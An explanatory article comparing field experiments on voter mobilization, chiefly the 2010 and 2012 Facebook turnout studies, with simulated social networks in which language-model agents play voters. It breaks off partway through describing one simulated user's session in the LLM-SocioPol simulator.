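# Simulated Online Networks as a Substitute for Field Experiments on Political Mobilization

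## Field experiments, simulated societies and the quantities they estimate

Political mobilization means getting people to take part in politics, above all to vote, rather than changing whom they support. Political scientists measure it with field experiments. They randomly choose which real people receive a message, such as a reminder to vote, in their ordinary setting, and then compare turnout between those who received it and those who did not. Since 2023, researchers have also used simulations. They build an artificial social network in which a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) plays each user, show the message to some or all of the simulated users, and count the simulated votes. Both methods produce a difference in turnout, in percentage points (pp), but the reasons for believing that difference are not the same.

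### Limits on experimenting with real voters

On the day of the 2010 US midterms, researchers ran a voting experiment on 61 million Facebook users. No one can rerun that election to test another message on the same electorate, as Sadegh Shirani points out in an interview reported in Kwok's *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over* (2025). A later election has different candidates, and by then the platform and its users have changed too. Shirani, a doctoral student at Stanford, later built a simulated version of the experiment with the professor Mohsen Bayati.

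An experiment of that size also needs the platform's consent, since outsiders cannot put a banner into Facebook's feed or see who saw it. Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave academics access for the 2020 US election. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes this as the first partnership of its kind by any technology company. Michael Wagner, the professor who served as the project's independent observer, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. He still argued against using the arrangement as a model, because the researchers had "independence by permission", a phrase he discusses in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

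An experiment on voters might also change who wins. Under American Political Science Association guidance, such a study poses minimal social risk only if it is too small to alter the result. In *Making a Difference*, Slough (2024) classified 129 preregistered electoral experiments and found that the written designs of just two discussed this possibility. Slough proposes treating a smaller share of a district's voters and avoiding close races. These remedies make the estimates less precise and exclude the races where a campaign most wants an answer. The rule is looser when a partner would have sent the message anyway, and Slough puts the 2010 Facebook experiment in this category. In that case, the researchers are responsible only for what random assignment changed.

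A simulation can be run without a platform's permission, and its votes don't affect who holds office. Understanding what random assignment does makes it easier to see what a simulation lacks compared with a field experiment.

### Potential outcomes and random assignment

The standard definition of a causal effect gives each voter $i$ two potential outcomes. $Y_i(1)$ is 1 if the voter would vote after receiving the message and 0 if not; $Y_i(0)$ is the same for a world in which the message never came. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between them:

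$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\bigr)$$

*Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) treats causal inference as a missing data problem because no one observes the same voter's outcome both with and without treatment. Ten hypothetical voters whose potential outcomes are all known can serve as an example.

| Voters | Vote without the message? | Vote with the message? |
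|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | yes | yes |
| E, F | no | yes |
| G, H, I, J | no | no |

Turnout is 40% if nobody gets the message and 60% if everybody does, so the true effect is 20 percentage points. Now suppose the message reaches only A to E, the people who follow political news. All five vote, and none of the other five do. Comparing turnout in the two groups gives an estimate of 100 percentage points, five times the true effect, because most of the people who got the message would have voted anyway.

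A lottery that picks five of the ten removes this bias. If it picks A, B, E, G and H, turnout is 60% among them and 40% among the rest, a difference of 20 pp. If it picks A, F, G, H and I, the difference is −20 pp, so the estimate from a single draw can be badly wrong. But there are 252 possible draws, and the average difference across them is exactly 20 pp, because every voter is equally likely to land in either group. This result does not depend on a theory of why people vote.

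The remaining error is noise, which only a larger sample can reduce. With turnout near 50%, a standard error of 0.1 percentage points requires about 500,000 people in each group. The 2010 Facebook experiment found an effect of about 0.4 percentage points, and a study of a few thousand voters would have been far too small to detect it.

### When friends influence each other

Giving each voter only two potential outcomes assumes that one person's vote does not depend on who else got the message. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. It fails when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome, which is called interference. A message that tells people which of their friends are voting is designed to cause interference.

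Suppose Ben gets a reminder to vote. He may forward it to his friend Ana, or he may vote and tell her that he did. Bhadra and Schweinberger use "spillover" only for the forwarded message. They call the second case "contagion" because Ben's own behaviour influences Ana. A broader definition of spillover that covers both suits voting studies better, because outcomes recorded at a single point in time do not reveal who influenced whom.

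Under interference, a voter has one potential outcome for every possible pattern of messages across the whole population. With ten voters, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, patterns. Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, picture a table with a row for each person and a column for each pattern, of which an experiment reveals only one column. Campaigns and platforms usually want to compare two columns, the one in which everybody gets the message and the one in which nobody does. Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014), in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, give the Facebook voting experiment as their example of this aim, and note that a connected network can be observed under only one assignment at a time.

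Write $W_i=1$ if person $i$ gets the message, and $W_{-i}$ for everyone else's assignments. The total effect is then

$$\tau_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\bigl\{Y_i(1,\dots,1)-Y_i(0,\dots,0)\bigr\}$$

For the two parts, Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, offer definitions that a single experiment can serve. The expectation $E$ averages over the random assignment:

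$$\tau_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}E\bigl\{Y_i(w_i{=}1;W_{-i})-Y_i(w_i{=}0;W_{-i})\bigr\}$$

$$\tau_{\text{spill}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}E\bigl\{Y_j(w_i{=}1;W_{-i})-Y_j(w_i{=}0;W_{-i})\bigr\}$$

The direct effect of a message is its effect on the recipient's own vote, and the spillover effect is the sum of its effects on everyone else's votes.

Four people are enough to show how these come apart. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev form a ring: Ana is friends with Ben and Dev, Chloe is also friends with Ben and Dev, and there are no other ties. Let each person's probability of voting follow a simple model that Hu and colleagues discuss:

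$$Y_i = \beta_1+\beta_2 W_i+\beta_3\times(\text{share of } i\text{'s friends who got the message})$$

If the baseline $\beta_1$ is 40%, the effect of one's own message $\beta_2$ is 4 percentage points, and the effect of having all one's friends messaged $\beta_3$ is 2 points, then the direct effect is 4 points. The spillover is 2 points, because a message to Ana raises the outcome by one point each for Ben and Dev.

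| Who gets the message | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Treated minus untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | – |
| Ana and Ben | 45 | 45 | 41 | 41 | 4 |
| Ana and Chloe | 44 | 42 | 44 | 42 | 2 |
| Everyone | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | – |

The total effect is 6 pp, but neither experiment estimates it. Untreated people are above the 40% they would show in a world without the message, because their treated friends have influenced them. The treated people fall short of 46% because some of their friends got no message. In a large network with independent assignment, both groups have about the same share of treated friends, so the effect of friends cancels out and the difference between the groups is the direct effect, 4 pp. (With only four people, the average over all possible pairs is a little lower, 3.3 pp, since treating Ana leaves fewer messages for her friends.) Karwa and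 colleagues conclude more generally that the ordinary difference in means estimates an expected direct effect, however large the sample.

Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the spillover in this model because the two influences do not overlap. Suppose instead that friends' messages move only people who got no message themselves. A message still has an effect of 4 pp on someone with no treated friends, and treated friends still have an effect of 2 pp on someone without a message, but the total effect is 4 pp, not 6. Karwa and colleagues therefore keep a separate term for the interaction between a person's own treatment and their neighbours' treatment.

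### From hand-written rules to language models

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual actors interact by following behavioural rules, so that the modeller can see the combined effect of their decisions. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, trace the method in social science to Thomas Schelling's segregation models of the early 1970s, in which households move away when too few neighbours belong to their own group. The rules are typically if-then statements. A turnout rule, for example, might add five percentage points to a person's probability of voting if at least two friends say they will vote. Critics complained that such rules oversimplified people, and that modellers often chose rules that seemed sensible without checking them against data.

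In the newer version, a language model replaces the rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the surrounding code that writes the prompts, processes the answers and tracks the agent's state. For a simulated voter, the harness might list an age, an occupation, a political leaning, some recent posts by friends and perhaps the mobilization message, then prompt the model to estimate how likely this person is to vote. It stores the answer and adds any new post to other users' feeds.

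For mobilization, the important change concerns $\beta_3$, the influence of friends. In a rule-based model, the modeller sets this value, and the simulation can calculate its effects in a complicated network but cannot estimate the value itself. With language-model agents, nobody sets it, and how strongly a simulated user responds to six friends who plan to vote depends on patterns the model learned from its training text. These agents can respond to the actual wording of a message, which no list of rules would have covered, but friend influence is no longer a stated assumption and has to be measured from the simulation's output like any other result. Larooij and Törnberg expect validation to get harder for related reasons: no one can trace why a model gave a particular answer, the same prompt can produce different answers, simulated members of a social group may be stereotypes, and the model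 may reproduce an event from its training data when the modeller wanted it to arise from the interactions.

### Running the same society twice

Researchers can restart a simulated society from the same point and change only the treatment. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) gave 20,000 simulated users fixed profiles, a starting network and a feed-ranking algorithm. They then ran the society with no message, with the message for everyone, and with the message for a growing share of users. For a message that named friends who planned to vote, the usual comparison of treated and untreated users gave an average effect of 3.9 percentage points. Comparing the run where everyone received the message with the run where no one did gave 5.6 percentage points. A field experiment could have produced only the first estimate, and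 researchers could not have known how far it fell below the second.

Two runs of the same simulated society can diverge even under identical treatment, because language models answer with some randomness and the users react to one another. Comparing a single pair of runs therefore mixes the effect of the message with chance. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, deal with this by pairing each run that contains a change with a baseline that is otherwise the same, and by repeating the pair across language models and wordings. They used this method to compare five behavioural rules in a simulated public-goods game, where agents decide how much to pay into a common pot. The strongest rule stood out with eight or more configurations, but the verdicts on all five rules together were much less stable. With 40 configurations, resampling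 reproduced the full set of verdicts only 80.4% of the time.

More runs can show what happens in the simulation, but not whether real voters would behave the same way. A field experiment shows one column of the table for real voters, while a simulation shows as many columns as the budget allows from a table that may not resemble it. The guarantee that random assignment provided for the ten voters also does not carry over to the simulation. A simulated effect applies to those voters only to the extent that simulated users respond to messages, and to each other, as they do.

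### Three claims a simulation may make

How close that resemblance has to be depends on the claim. The weakest claim is that a message works, or works better than another one. A simulation can get this right even if every number in it is wrong, and a campaign choosing between two drafts may need nothing more. The second claim, about the size of the effect, is harder to get right. With a million recipients, a direct effect of 0.4 pp means 4,000 extra votes and one of 4 pp means 40,000, which can decide whether the message is worth sending. The third claim is about process, for example that turnout rose because people saw that their friends were voting and not because the banner reminded them of the date.

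These claims need different evidence. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) recommends checks across prompts, random seeds and models even for exploratory findings. It also recommends testing plausible alternative specifications for claims about mechanisms, and broader coverage and greater precision for claims about interventions. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) is more restrictive and argues that such simulations are useful to social science mainly for uncovering patterns and suggesting hypotheses. That seems too strict as a general rule, because if a simulation's effect sizes had repeatedly matched those of field experiments, its estimates of effect size would deserve some trust too.

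Simulations most easily mislead about process, because a familiar-looking result feels like an explanation. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, compare prediction without mechanism to a barometer, which forecasts the weather without producing it. They grade simulations on a scale from 0 to 3. A sandbox of chatting agents with no stated target is at level 0. If the same agents reliably produce polarized discussion, the model reaches level 1, though the cause could be the prompts, the network or the feed algorithm. Level 2 requires a hypothesis about which parts of the simulation represent which real causes, and level 3 requires evidence for that hypothesis.

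Liu and colleagues found the problem in their own data. In a simulation of cooperation spreading from person to person, some rules changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so imitation could not have caused the change.

For mobilization, the process behind an effect matters as soon as someone wants to change the network. Two simulations could both produce a total effect of 6 percentage points, one with a direct effect of 4 and a spillover of 2, the other with a direct effect of 1 and a spillover of 5. Both would predict the same effect of sending the message to everyone. But if the platform then halved the influence of friends, for instance by showing fewer of their posts, the total effect would fall to 5 points in the first simulation and 3.5 in the second.

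## What field experiments on voting have found

Researchers can check a simulated effect on turnout only if they have a real one to compare it with. The Facebook experiments of 2010 and 2012 are the closest counterparts to a simulated social network, because they measured both the direct effect of a message and its effect on the recipients' friends. Experiments with canvassers, letters and online advertisements indicate how much the effect depends on the message, the voters and the election.

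### The 2010 Facebook experiment

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that included every US user aged 18 or over who opened Facebook on 2 November 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about 60 million of them to see a social message, 611,044 to see an informational message and 613,096 to a control group that saw no message.

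The informational message appeared at the top of the News Feed. It encouraged people to vote and contained a link for finding a polling place, a button reading "I Voted" and a counter of how many users had clicked it. The social message had all of this plus up to six profile pictures of friends who had clicked the button. Comparing the two messages isolates the effect of seeing that friends had voted.

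| Outcome | Social vs informational | Social vs control | Informational vs control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked "I Voted" | +2.08 (0.05) | – | – |
| Clicked the polling-place link | +0.26 (0.02) | – | – |
| Voted, according to official records | +0.39 (0.17) | +0.39 (0.17) | 0.00 (0.28) |

*Differences in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The control group had no button or link to click.*

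The social message raised turnout by 0.39 pp, while people who saw the informational message voted at the same rate as people who saw nothing. Bond and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that information alone gets people to vote. But the estimated effect of the informational message has a standard error of 0.28 pp, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.55 pp and includes an effect as large as that of the social message. The direct comparison between the two messages is better evidence that the faces mattered, since a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

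### Clicks and recorded votes

Adding the faces raised clicks on "I Voted" from 17.96% to 20.04%, a gain more than five times as large as the gain in recorded votes. Because clicking the button tells friends that one has voted, some of the extra clicks may have come from people who would have voted anyway and now wanted their friends to know. Others may have come from people who did not vote. Anyone who judged the message by its clicks would have greatly overestimated its effect on turnout. A simulated user's answer about whether it will vote is more like a click than a record in a voter file.

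Researchers who cannot get voting records must rely on people's own reports of whether they voted. Ferrali, Grossman and Larreguy (2023), in *Can low-cost, scalable, online interventions increase youth informed political participation*, recruited 7,521 young Moroccans through Facebook advertisements before the 2021 elections. They tested help with registration, a civics video and a tool that ranked parties by how closely they matched the user's views. None of the three raised average self-reported turnout. However, only 5.5% to 12.1% of participants in each recruitment round answered the post-election survey, so this result is weak evidence about the rest.

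American voter files record whether a person voted, though not for whom. The Facebook researchers obtained these files from 13 states, but Facebook did not want them to link individual users' accounts to voting records. *Yahtzee* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2013) describes their solution. They turned each registered voter's name and date of birth into a code, used the codes to sort voters into random groups of five, and counted how many people in each group had voted. Facebook sorted its users the same way and assigned each user the count for the matching group.

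The researchers could learn almost nothing about an individual from one round. If three of the five people in a group voted, a given user may be one of the three who voted, one of the two who didn't, or not on the register at all. But the researchers repeated the sorting dozens of times with new codes. A registered user who voted always adds one to the group's count of voters, so over many rounds that user's groups contain more voters than average, while the groups of a registered user who didn't vote contain fewer.

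This procedure matched about 6.3 million users and classified voters and nonvoters correctly about 95% of the time. The errors are unrelated to which message users received, so they cannot create an effect, but they make a real one look smaller. If 5% of voters and 5% of nonvoters are misclassified, the measured effect is 10% smaller than the real one.

The experiment included 61 million people, but its estimate was imprecise because only about one user in ten had a matched record. If the control group matched at the same rate, the estimate of turnout without a message rests on only about 63,000 people. The 95% interval for the social message's effect runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points. The matched users were also not quite typical. The researchers required an exact match on first name, last name and birth date, which excluded people with nicknames on their profiles, and younger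 users were harder to match than older ones.

### Influence between close friends

To measure spillover, Bond and colleagues first separated users' close friends from their other Facebook friends. They counted how often each pair of friends interacted on the site and classed a pair as close friends if they were at or above the 80th percentile, a cutoff they call arbitrary. By this definition, the average user had about ten close friends out of 149 Facebook friends. In a separate survey, the friends people interacted with most on Facebook were also the most likely to be close friends in real life.

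Friends tend to resemble each other, so the fact that two friends both vote is not evidence that one influenced the other. The researchers therefore compared users whose friend had been randomly assigned to get the social message with users whose friend had been assigned to the control group. Each close friend who got the message raised a user's probability of voting by 0.224 percentage points. Messages to other friends had no detectable effect on the user's voting and a very small effect (0.011 percentage points) on clicking the button.

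The researchers used a permutation test because ordinary standard errors would have been misleading. The same person counts as a friend of many others, and friends' votes are correlated, so a million friendships provide much less information than a million separate people would.

In the ring of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, suppose Ana and Chloe got the message, and Ben and Dev voted. That looks like influence, because both voters have two treated friends and both nonvoters have none. But with the same friendships and votes, the two messages could have been handed out in six ways. One reproduces the pattern, one reverses it, and the other four give everybody exactly one treated friend. Chance would produce the pattern one time in six, so it is poor evidence of influence.

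In a network of millions, researchers cannot list every possible reshuffled assignment, so they draw a large sample. For the effect of close friends on voting, 95% of the reshuffled estimates fell between −0.181 and 0.174 pp. The actual estimate, 0.224 pp, lies outside that range, which is evidence that the effect is not zero. A margin of error around 0.224 is a different range, roughly 0.04 to 0.40 pp if the estimate is about as noisy when influence is real as it is under reshuffling.

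Bond and colleagues add up the influence of all of a user's close friends and get 1.8 pp, more than four times the direct effect. Only 1% of users were in the control group, so about nine in ten users with ten close friends had no close friend in it, and hardly anyone had more than one. The comparison is therefore between people who had ten treated close friends and people who had nine. Multiplying that difference by the number of friends assumes that the first friend's message matters as much as the tenth's. The total is too low if one friend's example is usually enough, because the first friend then matters more, and too high if people respond only when most of their friends are voting.

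### The 2012 replication

In 2010, users who could see the banner could also see stories in their News Feed about friends who had clicked its button, so no one could tell how much each part contributed. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a second experiment, at the 2012 presidential election, in which the researchers assigned the banner and the stories separately. They gave 96% of users both, 2% only the banner, 1% only the stories and 1% neither.

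Turnout was 73.91% among the 150,139 matched users who got neither and 74.08% among the 14.5 million who got both. The difference of 0.17 pp has a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.40, so it could be due to chance. The researchers then adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010. Because past voting predicts present voting well, this removes noise and corrects for any accidental imbalance between the groups. The adjusted effect was 0.24 pp, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44, and a second method of adjustment gave the same result. The adjustment is standard, but the evidence for a direct effect in 2012 depends on it.

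The effect may be smaller in 2012 because it was measured across a different group, not because the message had become weaker. The 2010 estimate covers people who opened Facebook on election day, whereas the 2012 estimate covers all matched users, including those who never logged in. Jones and colleagues had to include everyone because some phone users assigned to the banner also got a notification, which brought people to Facebook who would otherwise have stayed away. If they had compared only users who logged in, the banner group would have included different kinds of people from the control group. After they rescaled for the share who logged in, the effect was 0.35 percentage points, close to the 2010 figure.

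The new design did not settle the question it was meant to answer. The estimated direct effects were 0.12 percentage points for the banner and 0.10 for the stories, and neither differed reliably from zero.

The spillover results were clearer. This time the researchers counted only the top tenth of friends by interaction as close, about five per person. Each close friend who got the banner raised a person's probability of voting by about 0.10 percentage points. When the data were randomly reshuffled 1,000 times, 99% of the estimates fell between −0.09 and 0.07. The estimate for a close friend assigned to the feed stories was 0.01 points, well within the range expected by chance. The stories had no button and no link to a polling place, so their position in the feed may not explain the smaller estimate.

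From these numbers, Jones and colleagues calculate that for every person whom the message mobilized directly, about two friends also voted:

$$\frac{5 \times 0.10}{0.24} \approx 2$$

The ratio is much less certain than it looks. Even if the friend effect were exactly 0.10, the ratio could be anywhere from about one friend to about seventeen, given the interval for the direct effect. The two experiments also defined close friends differently, so the drop from more than four in 2010 to two in 2012 cannot show that friends had become less influential.

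### What the vote totals assume

The best-known results of these experiments are numbers of votes. Bond and colleagues estimate that the 2010 message produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through close friends. The total of 340,000 is about 0.14% of the voting-age population. For 2012, Jones and colleagues estimate 90,000 direct and 180,000 indirect votes. They set out the method, which was the same in both years:

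$$\text{direct votes} = \frac{\text{effect} \times \text{matched recipients}}{\text{share of voter records obtained}} = \frac{0.0024 \times 14.5\text{ million}}{0.40} \approx 87{,}000$$

For the indirect votes, they replace the direct effect with the effect per close friend times five, the average number of close friends.

Dividing by 0.40 extends the result from the 13 states to the whole country, assuming that voters elsewhere responded the same way. The formula also sets the effect at zero for every recipient without a matched record. Some of these people were not registered, but others were registered under a name or birth date that differed from the one on their profile. If all 60 million recipients in 2010 had responded as the matched ones did, the direct total would have been about 234,000 votes, nearly four times the published figure.

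The assumption about unmatched users makes the published total conservative, but sampling error could make it too high or too low. Applying the same formula to the ends of the interval for the 2010 effect gives a direct total of about 10,000 to 110,000 votes, excluding unmatched users.

### Influence within households

*Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson 2008) studied housemates, whose ties are stronger than most Facebook friendships. Before the 2002 primaries in Denver and Minneapolis, canvassers visited homes with two registered voters. Whoever opened the door heard either an appeal to vote or a placebo appeal to recycle. The same kinds of people opened the door in both groups, so the housemates who did not answer were also comparable, and any difference in their turnout could be attributed to the voting appeal.

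Nickerson estimates that 60% of the increase in the likelihood of voting passed to the other person in the household. In one comparison, 56.3% of the 283 people who heard the appeal to vote voted, against 47.7% of the 279 who heard about recycling. Because the groups were small, that difference of 8.6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8 points, which makes the 60% estimate uncertain too.

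The housemate may also have overheard the canvasser. If so, the appeal influenced both people directly, and the 60% overstates how much one person's voting influences another's. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues (2017), in *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families*, avoided this problem by sending text messages to young Danes, since nobody else at home was likely to read them. Across two elections, about 30% of the effect reached other members of the household, though the direct effects were too small for the researchers to be certain that any of it did. They found no sign of an effect on parents who lived elsewhere. Living together may matter partly because people who share a home often go to vote together. In the researchers' survey of more than 4,000 voters, about 60% had gone to the polling station with another voter, usually a family member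 from the same home.

On Facebook, the effect of one close friend was 57% of the direct effect in 2010 and 42% in 2012, similar to the household estimates. The multipliers on Facebook are large because users have many close friends, not because each one has unusually strong influence. Still, it would be surprising if each of ten close friends on Facebook mattered about as much as the person one lives with. The rough margin of error for the 2010 friend effect extends down to about a tenth of the direct effect, so friends may well have influenced each other, but less than the published estimate suggests. Bond and colleagues think some of the influence they measured probably took place face to face, where Facebook had no record.

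### Letters and advertisements

Other kinds of messages have produced effects from zero to more than eight percentage points.

| Intervention | Election | Size of study | Change in turnout (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with the voting records of the household and its neighbours | Michigan primary, 2006 | 180,000 households, five groups | +8.1 |
| Letter with the household's own voting record | Michigan primary, 2006 | same study | +4.8 |
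| Letter with the recipient's own voting record | Midterms in 17 states, 2014 | 1.97 million people | +0.7 |
| Ballot-secrecy letter from a state official | Connecticut, 2010 | 69,488 people | +3.8 |
| Ballot-secrecy letter from a private group | Six states, 2014 | 281,929 people | +1.0 |
| Ballot-secrecy letter from a private group | Mississippi, 2014 | 12,738 people | −0.05 |
| Eight months of online advertisements | Five states, 2020 | 2 million people | −0.06 |

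*Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) reports the experiment with the Michigan letters. The most forceful letter listed which members of the household and which neighbours had voted in recent elections, and promised an updated list after the next one. Turnout was 37.8% among people who got it and 29.7% in the control group, an effect about twenty times that of the Facebook message. The letter also annoyed people. Many households phoned to ask to be taken off the mailing list, according to J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*.

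The milder letter, which showed only the household's own record, is known as the "Self" mailer. It raised turnout by 1.6 to 4.8 pp in published experiments, but nearly all of them were in quiet elections with low turnout. *The Generalizability of Social Pressure Effects on Turnout Across High-Salience Electoral Contexts* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2016) analysed a similar letter sent in 17 states during the 2014 midterms, when most of those states had contested races for senator or governor. The letter raised turnout by 0.7 pp, with little variation between states. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that campaigns had already reached many of the people who could be persuaded to vote.

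Publication bias may be another reason. If journals prefer striking results, small studies that happen to overestimate an effect are more likely to be published. The 2014 study was larger than all the earlier ones combined, but it could not separate this explanation from the first. The organisation that sent the letters had also mishandled the random assignment in homes with several people, and the researchers had to drop more than 440,000 of them from the analysis.

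Turnout rose in two experiments that sent a letter to people who had registered but never voted, telling them that nobody could find out how they voted. *The effect on turnout of campaign mobilization messages addressing ballot secrecy concerns* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2017) later tested almost the same wording in Mississippi and found no effect. The standard error was about 0.2 pp, small enough to rule out an effect of one point. Only 1.4% of the Mississippi control group voted, compared with 10% to 23% in the control groups of the six other states that year. Mississippi also had no competitive statewide or congressional race. The researchers suggest that a letter cannot mobilize people who are so unlikely to vote, or who see nothing at stake, but they thought of these explanations after seeing the result.

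The largest recent test of online advertising is a trial that Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2022) ran with Acronym, a left-leaning political organisation, and reported in *The impact of digital advertising on turnout*. Acronym spent $8.9 million on advertisements against Donald Trump in the 2020 campaign and withheld them from a random group of voters. People in the treatment group saw an average of 754 advertisements each. Average turnout did not change, and the 95% interval for the effect was −0.30 to 0.17 percentage points.

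That average may combine two opposite effects. The advertisements raised turnout by an estimated 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by an estimated 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, a difference that is barely statistically significant. The campaign was meant to change whom people supported, so its result does not contradict the Facebook findings about a reminder to vote. A simulation in which the advertisements affected nobody would match the average but could still be wrong about both groups.

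### Using these results as a yardstick

Comparisons between a simulation and the 2010 Facebook experiment should use the whole interval from 0.06 to 0.72 pp, not just the estimate of 0.39. Simulated direct effects of 0.1 and 0.7 pp would both be compatible with the experiment, but an effect of 4 pp would not. The spillover estimates are even less precise. They can rule out a simulation in which friends have no influence or an enormous one, but they cannot show whether the ratio of indirect to direct votes should be two or four.

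A small error is also easy to achieve with online messages. A prediction of no effect, which requires no knowledge of voters, would have been off by less than 0.4 percentage points for each of the two Facebook results and the advertising result, but by eight points for the letter about neighbours. A useful test therefore compares the simulation's accuracy with that of a simple guess across experiments with very different effects.

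The wording of a message is not enough to predict its effect. A language model given only the text of the ballot-secrecy letter would have no basis for predicting an effect of one percentage point in six states and none in Mississippi. It would also need information about how rarely the recipients voted and what was on the ballot. A simulation tuned to reproduce the 4.8-point effect of the milder Michigan letter would have predicted about seven times the effect that a similar letter had in 2014.

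## How a simulated voting experiment works

Shirani and Bayati built the simulator LLM-SocioPol to replay the 2010 Facebook experiment with language-model agents. It creates a population of simulated users, who read and react to posts for about a simulated month and then report whether they voted. Some parts of the simulation come from real data, some are the designers' choices, and language models generate the rest. The origin of each part matters because a simulation can't test anything its designers built into it.

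| Part | Where it comes from | What it settles before any message appears |
|---|---|---|
| Age, education, job and other traits | Data: 1994 US census records | Who the voters are |
| Follow links | Data: Twitter, then edited by a model | Whose posts a user is likely to see |
| Pairing of traits with accounts | Designers: random matching | How alike connected users are at the start |
| Interests and close friends | Model: GPT-4.1-Nano | Which topics fill the feed, and which friends count as close |
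| Political stance | Model: Claude Sonnet 4 | Roughly how often each user votes |
| Size of the model behind each user | Designers: a rule using education and job | Who gets the more capable model |
| Choice and order of posts | Designers | Friends' posts come first |
| Posts, likes, follows and next login | Model, under the designers' instructions | Likes go mostly to friends' posts, and replies are rare |
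| Voting likelihood | Model, reminded of the stance | Answers stay close to the stance |
| Final vote | Model, reminded of the last likelihood | Votes follow stated intentions |

### Building the population

The 20,000 users get their traits from *Census Income* (1996), a well-known machine learning practice dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository. It was extracted from the 1994 census database for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. The dataset includes only people over 16 who had some income and worked at least some hours each week. Most retired people are therefore missing, although older Americans vote at higher rates than younger ones. The records also lack party, voting history and state of residence, so they don't show whether a user faces a close race.

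The follow links come from Twitter. SNAP, Stanford's collection of network datasets, lists the full graph at 81,306 accounts and 1,768,149 links, or about 22 links per account. Following on Twitter can be one-sided, whereas Facebook friendship is mutual. The average user in the 2010 Facebook experiment also had nearly seven times as many connections.

Because the traits and the links come from unrelated sources, Shirani and Bayati pair them at random. At the start, a young nurse is no more likely to follow other young nurses than to follow elderly farmers. Real friends resemble each other, and there is some evidence that misplacing personas makes a simulation less accurate. *ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulated the 2026 Scottish Parliament election with census-based personas. When each persona stayed in its own constituency, the error in the parties' vote shares was 9.05 percentage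 points. Shuffling the same personas across constituencies raised it to 16.90. That test concerned geography and party choice, not friendship and turnout. A second test supports the use of a real network. In a simulation of how news of the Higgs boson spread, the error was 28% lower with the actual network than with a randomised one that had the same number of links.

Shirani and Bayati try to correct the mismatch with a round of calls to GPT-4.1-Nano, the smallest of the three OpenAI models they use. Each prompt contains a user's traits, the accounts that user follows, a random sample of other accounts and a list of possible interests. The model can add or drop follows, and it picks two to four interests and one to seven close friends. The prompt describes each candidate only by a short public profile, with facts such as education and occupation. Close friends in the Facebook experiment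 were people who often interacted, whereas simulated close friends are chosen from these profiles and have no shared history or home.

A different model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, then gives each user a political stance. This label combines ideology with a habit of voting or not voting, as in "moderate swing voter" or "conservative-leaning low-turnout". It stays the same throughout to keep users consistent from one session to the next. The label is used in place of a voting record, but it is the model's guess from demographic facts.

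That guess affects the size of any later treatment effect. Suppose a message persuades one in ten waverers and nobody else. Turnout rises by 2 percentage points if 20% of the population are waverers, but by 4 if the model has labelled 40% as waverers.

GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-Mini or GPT-4.1-Nano generates each user's behaviour, with the more capable models assigned to users with more education and more demanding jobs. Shirani and Bayati justify this with evidence that political knowledge varies across the population, but that doesn't show that a small model behaves like a poorly informed voter. The rule also makes differences between groups hard to interpret. If less-educated users responded more strongly to a message, the cause could be their profile or the model. Running the same users on all three models would separate the two.

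### One session with User 16

The paper's worked example is User 16, a 28-year-old Black man who has never married, has a bachelor's degree and works very long hours in craft and repair. He is interested in racial equality, gender equality, wellness and history. His four close friends appear only as ID numbers.

A simulated user logs in during round 19, 11 days before the election. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the program adds a short summary of his past activity to the prompt: he last logged in during round 13, liked two posts, and put his likelihood of voting at 2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

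Next comes a feed of up to five posts, which the program assembles in three stages:

1. It keeps posts that he has not seen, or that have new replies since he saw them.
2. It draws from four pools in fixed proportions: posts on his interests, posts by accounts he follows, popular posts, and an exploratory pool of others.
3. It puts posts by accounts he follows at the top, then posts those accounts have liked or answered, then posts with the most engagement overall.

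The first post in his feed is a short statement in favour of equality and unity. Alongside the text, he sees that the author is a local-government worker in a protective service whom he does not follow, and that an account he follows has liked the post.

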